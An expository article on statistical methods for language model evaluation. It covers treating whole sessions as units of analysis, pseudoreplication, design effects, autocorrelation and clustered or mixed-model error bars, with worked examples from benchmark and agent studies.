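# The whole session as the unit of analysis in language model evaluation

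## What a session is and why its turns are not independent observations

A large language model is a program that takes a text as input and continues it. Developers and researchers mostly test these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The evaluator scores the model's answer to each question and reports an average with a margin of error. To compute the margin, the evaluator must decide what counts as one observation, which statisticians call the unit of analysis. When a benchmark consists of separate questions, the natural unit is the question. The choice is much less obvious for a conversation of forty messages, or for an agent (a model that works through a task by issuing commands and receiving the results). Choosing the wrong unit can make the margin of error several times too small.

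A prompt is the text someone sends to the model. The context is everything the model has as input when it produces a reply: standing instructions, earlier messages, its own earlier replies and the newest prompt. A turn is one message to the model plus its reply. When the model works as an agent, the message is often the output of a program, such as an error log. A session is one continuous context, from the first message to the last, in which the model has the earlier turns as input. Papers also call a session a conversation, run, trajectory or episode. A fresh context is a new session that contains nothing from earlier questions.

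### How one reply gets into the next

At the first turn, the model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of the prompt, and the software usually draws a reply at random from them. The input at the second turn consists of the first prompt, that reply, and the second prompt, so the result of the random draw stays in the input for the rest of the session. Mistakes stay in the input too. Suppose a user asks for an analysis of a company's accounts, and at turn 2 the model takes a monthly figure for an annual one. The figure remains in the context at turns 3 to 10, and every calculation that uses it is wrong. An evaluator who scores each turn separately records eight or nine errors that all come from one mistake.

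Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, points out that the user also makes turns dependent, because the user's next message responds to what the model just wrote, and the model's next reply depends on both. Turns can also be dependent because of how the session began. Some sessions start with a hard task or a vague request, and all their turns share that handicap, so their scores would be correlated even if the model never saw its own replies.

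Separate fresh contexts do not influence one another in this way. In an ordinary evaluation the model's parameters stay fixed between sessions, so if the system carries over no memory or files, the reply to question 7 cannot alter the reply to question 8. The scores can still be correlated, because two questions about the same passage may well be hard for the same reason, which clustered standard errors account for.

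### Three quantities that an evaluation might estimate

An estimand is the exact quantity an evaluation is meant to estimate. When sessions have more than one turn, "the model's accuracy" is too vague to be an estimand.

*Accuracy in a fresh context* is the share of questions the model answers correctly when each question has its own session. The unit of analysis is the question.

*Accuracy at a given turn*, say turn 20, is the probability of a right answer after nineteen earlier turns of some stated kind, which are part of the test conditions. Each session has only one turn 20, so the unit is the session's score at that turn, and a hundred sessions give a hundred observations whether they run for 20 turns or 200.

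*Success of the whole session* is the probability that the task gets done, for example that the program works at the end or the customer has the right refund. Each session yields one success or failure, so the session is again the unit of analysis.

A model's accuracy on the same question can differ between a fresh context and a later turn. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, had twelve models make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a piece of code was ready for production. Each item came either directly after the standing instructions or after 5 to 50 earlier judgements, and in some conditions 90% of the earlier answers were the same, either "yes" or "no". The conversation history moved the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average. Both accuracy figures are valid, but the fresh-context figure is relevant to a code-review tool that opens a new context for each submission,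 not to one that runs submissions through one long conversation.

The same accuracy at each turn can produce very different success rates for whole sessions. Suppose a task takes 20 turns, any wrong turn spoils the result, and a model is right 95% of the time at every turn. If errors are independent, $0.95^{20}$ of the sessions succeed, or about 36%. If 5% of sessions are wrong at every turn and the rest have no errors, 95% succeed. The turn-level averages would be the same in both cases.

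### Pseudoreplication

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 sessions of 10 turns each and analyzes the 1,000 scores with a formula that assumes they are independent. Ecologists call this error pseudoreplication. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) defined it as testing for the effect of a treatment with an error term that is inappropriate to the hypothesis. This usually happens because the supposed replicates are repeated samples from a single treated unit or depend on one another.

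Hurlbert's example is a field of beetles and a herbicide that is assumed to have no effect on them. In one design, an ecologist splits the field in half, treats one half, and counts the beetles in several sample squares in each. The halves look alike, but one has 52 beetles per square metre and the other has 50. In the other design, the ecologist marks out many small plots across the field, chooses at random which to treat, and counts the beetles once in every plot. Both designs use the same significance test, with the false positive rate set to 5%.

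With 3 samples per half, the split field produces a false alarm 6% of the time. The rate rises to 16% with 30 samples, 42% with 100, and 88% with 300. With the randomised plots, it stays at 5% however many samples are taken. The halves of the split field really do differ, and more samples make the difference easier to detect, but the herbicide does not cause it. An evaluator makes a similar mistake with language models by running one long session with system prompt A and one with system prompt B, scoring 300 turns of each, and announcing that B is better.

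Of the 101 field experiments in Hurlbert's survey that applied significance tests, 48 involved pseudoreplication. Hurlbert uses the term temporal pseudoreplication for cases where a researcher samples a single unit on successive dates and treats the dates as replicates. This description fits a chat log almost exactly. Schessl also uses the word pseudoreplication for entering the turns of a conversation into a test as separate rows.

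Hurlbert accepts taking many samples from each unit, since they give a more precise estimate of that unit's value. The recommended analysis is to average them into one number per unit. For the evaluator above, that means using 100 session averages instead of 1,000 turn scores. This procedure is safe, but it doesn't show how much information the nine extra turns per session added.

### The variance of an average of correlated scores

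The answer comes from the variance of an average. A'Hern (2021), in *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency*, starts with two scores, $X$ and $Y$, each with variance $s^2$ and with correlation $\rho$ between them:

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{X+Y}{2}\right)=\frac{s^2}{4}+\frac{s^2}{4}+\frac{2\rho s^2}{4}=\frac{s^2}{2}(1+\rho)$$

The average of two turn scores, each with variance $s^2$, has variance $s^2/2$ if the scores are uncorrelated, but still $s^2$ if their correlation is 1, because the second score is then a copy of the first.

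For $m$ scores, the sum contains $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, one for each ordered pair. If every pair has the same correlation, dividing by $m^2$ gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean})=\frac{s^2}{m}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right]$$

The correlation between the scores of any two turns in the same session is called the intraclass correlation (ICC), and it equals the share of the total variance that lies between sessions. Each score can be modeled as the session's own level plus noise particular to the turn. Two turns in the same session share only the level, so their covariance is the between-session variance, and dividing that by the total variance gives the ICC.

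Dependence inflates the variance by the factor in square brackets, $1+(m-1)\times\mathrm{ICC}$, which is called the design effect. Dividing the actual number of scores by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give the same precision.

For 100 sessions of 10 turns with an ICC of 0.2, the design effect is $1+9\times0.2=2.8$. The 1,000 scores therefore carry as much information as $1{,}000/2.8$, or about 357, independent observations. If the model is right 70% of the time, the naive 95% margin of error is 2.8 percentage points and the correct one is 4.8. An ICC of 0.2 is neither extreme nor trivial. At 70% accuracy, it means that success rates vary across sessions with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. In education research, where the clusters are classes or seminar groups, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational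 Research* puts most ICCs between 0.00 and 0.20.

Even a tiny ICC can make the naive standard error much too small when clusters are large, because the design effect multiplies the ICC by $m-1$. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* calculates that, with an ICC of 0.01, the standard error should be 1.04 times the naive one with 10 observations per cluster, 1.41 times with 100, and 3.31 times with 1,000, which is no longer an unusual number of steps for an agent run.

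The formula applies to any kind of cluster. Temkit grouped 8,387 bias scores by item. Each score compared a model's answers to an item with and without a history. With about 133 scores per item and an ICC of 0.066, the scores were equivalent to roughly 870 independent observations.

### When the correlation fades

If every pair of turns is equally correlated, turn 1 is as informative about turn 50 as about turn 2. That is plausible when the correlation comes from the difficulty of the task, but less so when it comes from something in the last reply that soon loses its influence.

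Zięba (2010), in *Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data*, gives the general formula for a series of $n$ scores. Write $\rho_k$ for the autocorrelation at lag $k$, the correlation between scores $k$ turns apart. There are $n-k$ such pairs, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean})=\frac{s^2}{n^2}\left[n+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}(n-k)\rho_k\right]$$

Setting every $\rho_k$ to the ICC recovers the design effect. The usual model of fading dependence is the first-order autoregressive process, in which each score's deviation from the average equals $r$ times the previous deviation plus new noise. The correlation is then $r$ between neighbouring turns, $r^2$ at two turns' distance, $r^3$ at three, and so on. In a long series the pairs that matter are close together, so $(n-k)/n$ is nearly 1 and the sum is nearly the geometric series $r+r^2+r^3+\dots=r/(1-r)$.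 The variance grows by a factor of $1+2r/(1-r)=(1+r)/(1-r)$, and therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

With $r=0.5$, three turns provide about as much information as one independent observation. If a model tended to overcorrect after each error, $r$ would be negative and the effective number of observations would exceed $n$.

The short formula is an approximation for long series, but many conversations have few turns. *T-statistic for Autoregressive process* (2018) derives the exact variance, which subtracts a term that shrinks as $n$ grows. For 10 turns with $r=0.8$, the short formula gives 1.1 effective observations and the exact one gives 1.8.

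The two patterns of dependence can look similar in short sessions but differ greatly in longer ones. The table gives the number of independent observations one session is worth, calculated from the exact variance in both columns.

| Turns in the session | Equal correlation, ICC = 0.2 | Fading correlation, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 33.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 333.8 |

If every pair of turns in a session is equally correlated, the variance of the session's average never falls below $\mathrm{ICC}\times s^2$, so a session is never worth more than $1/\mathrm{ICC}$ independent observations. With an ICC of 0.2, that limit is 5. Extending the 100 sessions from 10 turns to 100 would raise the effective sample size from 357 to 481. Doubling the number of sessions, with 10 turns each, would raise it to 714.

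Medical researchers reach this ceiling when they can enrol more patients but not more clinics. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) describes a planned trial of breastfeeding support with 20 midwifery teams in each arm. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take 385 women per arm if the women were independent. Estimates of the ICC from similar trials ranged from 0.005 to 0.07. At 0.005, a team can provide as much information as up to 200 independent women, so 20 teams are enough. At 0.07, a team can provide as much information as about 14.3 independent women at most, or 286 for the whole arm, so the trial can't reach the equivalent of 385 however many women each team recruits.

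If the correlation between turns fades to zero, there is no such ceiling, and more turns keep adding information at a steady rate. If some of the correlation persists, that part sets its own ceiling. This can happen through path dependence, in which an early event lastingly changes the rest of the session. Ten-turn sessions are a poor guide to which pattern holds at turn 500. The autoregressive formula also assumes that the series is stationary, meaning that its average, variance and correlations stay the same throughout. If accuracy declines over a session, the average over all turns doesn't describe its start or its end, even with a correct margin of error.

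In practice, the evaluator doesn't know $r$ and has to estimate it from the same scores. Zwiers and von Storch (1993), in *Taking Serial Correlation into Account in Tests of the Mean*, simulated this for climate series and found that the corrected test still gave too many false positives unless the effective sample size was above about 30. A session of 100 turns with $r=0.5$ has an effective sample size only slightly above that.

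### Comparisons within a session

Zwiers and von Storch warn that a set of correlated data has no single effective sample size, because the number depends on the statistic being estimated. All the figures so far are for an average. For a difference between two conditions, the same dependence can make the estimate more precise.

Say the evaluator wants to compare two ways of phrasing a request, A and B. If both phrasings occur in the same session, whatever makes that session easy or hard affects both, and subtracting one score from the other removes it. For one score of each kind,

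$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)=s^2+s^2-2\rho s^2=2s^2(1-\rho)$$

If the two scores were independent, each with variance $s^2$, their difference would have variance $2s^2$. Positive correlation lowers that variance and makes the comparison more precise. *Design effect in multicenter studies* (Vierron and Giraudeau, 2009) gives matched pairs a design effect of $1-\mathrm{ICC}$, which is below 1 when the ICC is positive.

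The earlier example had 100 sessions of 10 turns, with equal correlation and an ICC of 0.2. If 50 sessions use only phrasing A and the other 50 use only phrasing B, the design effect is 2.8, and the 1,000 scores compare the phrasings as precisely as 357 independent scores would. If every session contains five turns of each phrasing, the design effect is 0.8, and the comparison is as precise as one based on 1,250 independent scores. An evaluator who treated the scores as independent would overstate the precision of the first comparison and understate that of the second.

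Many datasets fall between these extremes, particularly logs of real use, where nobody assigned the conditions. Vierron and Giraudeau give a general design effect for these cases, $1+(S-1)\times\mathrm{ICC}$, where $S$ measures how unevenly the two groups are spread over the clusters. Their example has ten hypothetical medical centres, an ICC of 0.10 and a quarter of all patients in one group. The design effect is 0.91 when each centre has roughly the same mix, 1.48 when the mix varies widely, and 4.28 when each centre has patients from one group only.

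If correlation fades with distance, the gain in precision also depends on how far apart the turns are. When neighbouring turns have a correlation of $r=0.5$, the difference between them has half the variance it would have if they were independent, but for turns five apart the variance is only about 3% lower. Placing A and B close together therefore makes the comparison more precise, but it also raises the risk of carryover, in which the answer to A changes the answer to B.

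## How single-prompt benchmarks compute their uncertainty

Most benchmarks put every question to the model in a fresh context, so no reply can influence the next one. Experimenters never have this much control over people, because a person who has answered a question remembers it, tires, and improves with practice. Waiting a week before asking again doesn't erase the memory, and asking someone else means testing a different person. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach et al., 2026) describes a language model as having "no memory across calls". An evaluator can ask it the same question 64 times and get 64 independent draws from the same distribution of answers, as long as no memory or files carry over and the developer doesn't update the model during the test.

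### The standard error and its clustered version

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, hypothetical population of similar questions. The score on question $i$ is $s_i=x_i+\epsilon_i$. Here $x_i$ is the average score the model would get over endless attempts at that question, and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of one attempt. With $n$ independent questions and an average score of $\bar{s}$, the standard error of that average is

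$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2}$$

and the 95% confidence interval is $\bar{s}\pm1.96\times\mathrm{SE}$. A model that gets 80% of 400 questions right has a standard error of 2 percentage points and a margin of error of 3.9.

Many benchmarks break the assumption of independent questions even though every question has its own context. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. For these cases Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for data that come in groups:

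$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2=\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}}d_i\,d_j$$

Here $d_i=s_i-\bar{s}$ is how far a score lies above or below the average, and the sum includes every pair of questions from the same cluster once. If scores in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products of their deviations are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains. Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models.

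| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Squaring the ratio of the clustered standard error to the unclustered one gives the design effect. For DROP it is about 9.3, so the benchmark's 9,622 questions carry as much information as roughly 1,000 independent ones. MGSM has a design effect of 3.5 and ten questions per cluster, which implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.28.

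Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends using the unit of randomization, such as the passage of text, as the cluster. The same formula works for conversations if the clusters are sessions and $i$ and $j$ are turns. It requires no assumption about whether the correlation between turns fades, because it adds up whatever correlation is in the scores. The sessions must be independent, and there must be a fair number of them.

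### Several answers per question, and two models on the same questions

An evaluator can reduce the luck in each score by asking for $K$ answers to every question and averaging them. The variance of the benchmark score is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s})=\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathrm{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of single answers to question $i$. Only the second term shrinks with $K$. In Miller's example the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller also warns against entering all $Kn$ answers into the formula as if they were separate questions. That is pseudoreplication again, with the question as the cluster.

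When two models answer the same questions, an evaluator can make a paired comparison by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and computing the standard error of the differences. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of frontier models. If both models' scores have the same variance, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a proportion equal to the correlation, here 30% to 70%, without more data.

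An evaluator can use the same reasoning to work out how large a benchmark must be. Miller calculates that detecting a difference of 3 percentage points four times out of five requires 969 questions. This seems to be a mistake, because the calculation uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference, while the stated correlation of 0.5 gives 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 727. Either way, a benchmark of 50 or 100 tasks is too small to distinguish two closely matched models.

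### Small benchmarks

These formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent scores follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, accept the formulas for benchmarks with thousands of questions but advise against them below a few hundred, where the error bars are usually far too small. For example, if a model solves 20 tasks out of 20, the scores don't vary, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. But a model with a true accuracy of 86% would get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

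Agent tasks can cost hundreds of dollars each, so small samples are common. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, addresses evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Its statistical models group repeated answers by question, questions by subject, and subjects by broader domain. Estimates at each level also use data from the other levels, which statisticians call partial pooling. A language model's estimate for one subject moves towards its average in related subjects, and it moves further if the model has tried five tasks in that subject than if it has tried fifty. This method requires more assumptions, because an evaluator has to choose prior distributions, which express what values are plausible before seeing the data. With five tasks, that choice can affect the estimates a good deal.

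### Which accuracy the error bar refers to

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty is how the model would do on another attempt at the same questions. Generalized accuracy has wider intervals because they also account for the chance involved in which questions were chosen. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without good evidence that they differ in generalized accuracy. Miller's standard error is for generalized accuracy.

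Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and compared simple averages with generalized linear mixed models. The mixed models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals. They also split the variance into a part between questions and a part between attempts at the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, gives the example of two sets of tasks on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. Results varied more between questions, and less between attempts at the same question, on word problems about simple tables than on judging whether an argument is logically valid. The average doesn't show this difference, which matters when deciding whether to spend money on more questions or more attempts.

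### A mixed model, term by term

Suppose several models each answer the same questions several times, and $y_{imr}$ is 1 if model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly on attempt $r$. A simple mixed model is

$$\operatorname{logit}P(y_{imr}=1)=\beta_0+\beta_m+u_i,\qquad u_i\sim N(0,\sigma_u^2)$$

The logit of a probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the odds. It is 0 at 50%, 0.85 at 70% and 2.2 at 90%, and modeling it keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 100%. The term $\beta_0$ is the log-odds that a reference model answers a question of average difficulty correctly. The term $\beta_m$ is how much better or worse model $m$ does than the reference model. Because the evaluator cares about these particular models, each gets its own number, called a fixed effect. The term $u_i$ is how easy question $i$ is. It is a random effect, which means the regression treats it as a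 draw from a normal distribution and estimates the variance $\sigma_u^2$, so the results can apply to questions outside the benchmark.

Researchers already use mixed models with a random effect for each item when they have several observations per item. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) has a random effect for each prompt because the same prompt recurs under several conditions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) has one for each scientific paper because each paper has several review comments. In that study, the difference in correctness between the best-rated human reviewer and GPT-5.2 had a p-value of 0.046 in a paired comparison of paper averages and below 0.001 in the mixed model. The study attributes this to the mixed model's greater power. Another possible reason is that the mixed model assumes the same gap between reviewers in every paper (on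 the log-odds scale). If the gap varies from paper to paper, the mixed model's p-value is too small.

### Adding the session

Now suppose one model goes through 200 sessions of 20 questions, in a newly shuffled order each time. The evaluator can add a session effect and an effect of the turn's position:

$$\operatorname{logit}P(y_{ist}=1)=\beta_0+u_i+v_s+\gamma(t-1),\qquad v_s\sim N(0,\sigma_v^2)$$

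Here $v_s$ raises or lowers the log-odds of a correct answer at every turn of session $s$, and $\gamma$ is the change in log-odds with each further turn. With $\beta_0=0.85$, $\sigma_v=1$ and $\gamma=-0.04$, accuracy on an average question in an average session falls from 70% at turn 1 to 52% at turn 20. Accuracy starts at 86% in a session one standard deviation above average and at 46% in a session one standard deviation below. The random shuffle is essential because if question 7 always came at turn 7, we couldn't separate the effect of its difficulty from the effect of its position.

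The 70% figure should be reported as the accuracy in an average session. The average accuracy across all sessions at turn 1 is about 67%, and the two differ because the logit is nonlinear. To estimate accuracy at a given turn, an evaluator has to average the predicted probabilities over sessions.

A random session effect describes sessions that are good or bad throughout. It makes every pair of turns in a session equally correlated on the log-odds scale, so it can't represent a mistake that affects the next two replies and then fades. Its estimate also doesn't depend on the order of successes and failures. Suppose two sessions have the same questions at the same turns and eight errors each, but one has errors scattered throughout and the other has none through turn 12 and then one at every turn. The estimated $v_s$ is the same for both, although something probably happened at turn 13 of the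 second session that an evaluator would want to find.

Some of this is easy to fix. A separate slope for each session lets some sessions deteriorate while others hold steady, and including the previous turn's score lets errors carry over. But a better fit doesn't show why a session went badly. A low $v_s$ can come from a hard task at the start or from an unlucky first reply that spoiled the rest.

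### Repeated runs of agents

Evaluators often score only the end of an agent's session, so each run is one observation. Repeating the run in a fresh context shows how much the outcome depends on chance. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran models 64 times on each of the 165 questions of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that often requires web searches and other tools. They also used 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents.

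Mustahsan and colleagues report an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) with the question as the cluster, and read a high value as a sign of consistent behaviour across runs. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o got 6.6% right with an ICC of 0.304, and GPT-5 got 44.2% right with an ICC of 0.629. The researchers conclude that GPT-5 is the more consistent of the two.

That conclusion doesn't follow. Based on the reported variances, the variance between runs of the same question was about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's results varied more. The ICC rose because the variance between questions grew eightfold. GPT-4o failed almost every question, so its results differed little from one question to another. The ICC is useful for planning how many runs to make, but it also depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty, so the variance between runs is better for comparing models'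 consistency.

Their paper also uses the wrong unit in its printed formula for the standard error, which divides by the total number of runs. Miller warns against this. For GPT-4o on GAIA's easiest level, that formula would give a margin of 1.4 percentage points. The interval in the results has a margin of 8.7 points, which fits a calculation from the 53 question averages. The larger margin is the correct one for generalized accuracy.

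When the total number of runs is fixed, it is usually better to use more questions than to run each question more times. Mustahsan and colleagues consider 400 runs when the variance between questions is five times the variance between runs of the same question. Running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 questions 40 times each.

Wiedmann and colleagues studied the role of chance in longer scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images with the help of a specialist model. They varied the information an agent received, its reasoning, the instructions to check its answer, the time limit and the size of the language model. They ran each of the 432 resulting configurations five times on each of four tasks, for a total of 8,640 runs. On the three tasks where the specialist model was the better tool, about 54% of the variance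 in scores among genuine attempts was between runs of the same configuration. Even the average of five runs had a wide confidence interval.

### Why more tasks may not help

Random variation between runs and differences between questions are only two sources of variance. Psychologists who study tests can handle many sources at once with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. A researcher first estimates how much variance comes from each feature of the test, such as the questions, the raters and their interactions. The researcher then uses these estimates to predict how precise a different design would be, for example one with half as many questions and twice as many raters.

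*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines uncertainty in evaluations where other language models score the answers. In a safety test with 141 items and three judge models, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements between judges over particular items accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. In this test and one on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included all these sources.

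More data made the problem worse because the intervals kept narrowing around one judge's opinion. In simulations with matches from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two replies is better, nominal 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt contained the true value only 78% of the time with 2,000 matches. Using three judges and three prompts in the safety test would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Three judges are too few to estimate precisely how much judges differ in general, so the ranking of the sources of uncertainty is more reliable than the exact percentages.

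Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, ask the corresponding question about leaderboards. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that carries out its commands and manages its context. If $T$ tasks and $S$ scaffolds go into a ranking of language models, the reliability $R$ of the ranking is

$$R=\frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}}+\dfrac{V_{\text{task}}}{T}+\dfrac{V_{\text{scaffold}}}{S}+\dfrac{V_{\text{rest}}}{TS}}$$

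The numerator $V_{\text{model}}$ is the variance between language models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. In the denominator, $V_{\text{task}}$ reflects models that are good at particular tasks, $V_{\text{scaffold}}$ reflects models that suit particular scaffolds, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is everything else. A value of 1 means the ranking would stay the same with new tasks and scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks the terms divided by $T$ toward zero but leaves $V_{\text{scaffold}}/S$ unchanged. This limits the benefit of more tasks, just as a fixed number of sessions limits the benefit of extra turns.

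Hardy and colleagues estimated these variances from 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Rankings of complete agents, each a fixed pair of model and scaffold, had reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994. Rankings of the underlying language models had reliabilities of 0.148 to 0.841, and adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise none of them by more than about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

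Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so the separate estimates are very uncertain. The data also contain few repeated runs of the same model, scaffold and task. $V_{\text{rest}}$ therefore includes both the variance that Wiedmann and colleagues found between identical runs and real differences in what a model and scaffold can do on a particular task, with no way to separate the two.

### Error bars in published results, and the accuracy they leave out

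Some published intervals cover only the variation between attempts. For the test results in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI resampled the attempts at each problem and noted, in a passage Messing quotes, that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". The leaderboard intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work on a command line, also cover only the variation between reruns of its 89 tasks. They separate 4 of 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing included the variation between tasks and between scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16. The leaderboard's intervals are reasonable for benchmark accuracy under one scaffold, but people generally read a leaderboard as a ranking of the models.

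System cards now also include conversations. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports single-turn and multi-turn safety results separately. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but it did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic added multi-turn tests about elections. An evaluator who scores every reply in such tests has to cluster the standard error by conversation, and also by scenario if several conversations start from the same one.

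Separate multi-turn tests are necessary because prompts in fresh contexts measure accuracy only in a fresh context. Repeated agent runs also measure whether the whole session succeeds, but not accuracy at a given turn. In the example with $\gamma=-0.04$, adding a million questions to a single-prompt benchmark would estimate accuracy at turn 1 almost exactly, but would provide no evidence of the later decline because the benchmark never includes a turn 20.

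## How many independent observations a conversation holds

To find out how much information a set of conversations holds, an evaluator has to estimate the dependence between turns from the conversations themselves. Schessl did this for 202 conversations that German-speaking users had with ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude. They contain 11,639 turns in total and range from 11 to 507 turns each, with a median of about 36. Schessl computed 66 metrics for every turn, such as how far its meaning had moved since the previous one. A language model then gave each reply three yes-or-no labels, one for whether it was manipulative and two for related patterns, such as redefining a familiar term.

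Schessl looked for metrics that correlate with the labels. In the April 2026 version of the paper, 81 correlations were significant when all 11,639 turns were treated as independent, and 47 remained after a correction for dependence. Schessl has since revised and retitled the paper, and the new figures are less favourable to turn-level findings.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
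| Users | 5 | 4 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation of the metrics | 0.057 to 0.928 | −0.393 to 0.922 |
| Correlations significant if turns are independent | 81 | 65 |
| Still significant after correction | 47 | 35 |
| Share that lost significance | 42% | 46.2% |
| Findings that passed the correction: replication in held-out conversations | 57% | 28.6% |
| Findings that failed it: replication in held-out conversations | 30% | 9.5% |

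The highest autocorrelations come from the way the metrics are built. In the first version, running totals have an autocorrelation of 0.928. A running total at turn 30 includes everything it included at turn 29, so it would be highly autocorrelated even if the turns were unrelated. Averages over the last 20 turns reach 0.910 because neighbouring averages share 19 turns. The distance between the numerical representations of two consecutive turns has the lowest autocorrelation, 0.057. By the autoregressive formula, the 11,639 turns are equivalent to about 435 independent observations for the running totals and 10,394 for the distances. Metrics of wording and structure are in between, with an autocorrelation of about 0.5 and about 3,880 independent observations.

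Schessl also surveyed about 30 papers from 2020 to 2025 that report turn-level statistics on conversations. Twenty-six ignored the dependence between turns. The other four included it in their models but didn't correct their significance tests for it. Because the list includes large collections of chat logs, such as LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, for which significance tests are secondary, the survey is better evidence of common practice in the field than of how many published findings are wrong.

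### From autocorrelation to a corrected p-value

The correction begins with the lag-1 autocorrelation of a metric within each conversation. If $x_t$ is the metric at turn $t$ and $\bar{x}$ is its average in that conversation, the usual estimate is

$$\hat\rho_x=\frac{\sum_{t=2}^{n}(x_t-\bar{x})(x_{t-1}-\bar{x})}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(x_t-\bar{x})^2}$$

If the model is right three times, wrong three times and then right twice in an eight-turn conversation, the estimated lag-one autocorrelation is 0.39. Schessl averages these estimates over all conversations and uses the average in the autoregressive formula to calculate an effective sample size. Schessl assumes that each conversation contributes at least one independent observation, so the effective sample size cannot fall below the number of conversations.

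Schessl's worked example is a metric with an autocorrelation of 0.8 over 200 turns. Its correlation with a yes-or-no label is $r_{xy}=0.15$. The standard test computes

$$t=r_{xy}\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r_{xy}^2}}=0.15\sqrt{\frac{198}{0.9775}}\approx2.13$$

which gives $p=0.034$. A correlation this far from zero would turn up about 3 times in 100 if there were no true association and the turns were independent. But the effective sample size is $200\times0.2/1.8$, or about 22.2. With that in place of 200, $t$ falls to 0.68 and $p$ rises to 0.50 (Schessl prints 0.51). The correlation itself is still 0.15.

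### The label has an autocorrelation too

A correlation involves two series, and this calculation uses the autocorrelation of only one. The statistician M. S. Bartlett published a formula with both in 1935. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, give it for two first-order autoregressive series that have no true correlation with each other:

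$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-\rho_x\rho_y}{1+\rho_x\rho_y}$$

Chance correlations between autocorrelated series arise when both drift slowly and their highs and lows happen to line up. If the label varies randomly from turn to turn, a long high stretch of the metric coincides with both values of the label about equally often, so the metric's autocorrelation doesn't make chance correlations more likely. The result in Schessl's example depends heavily on the label.

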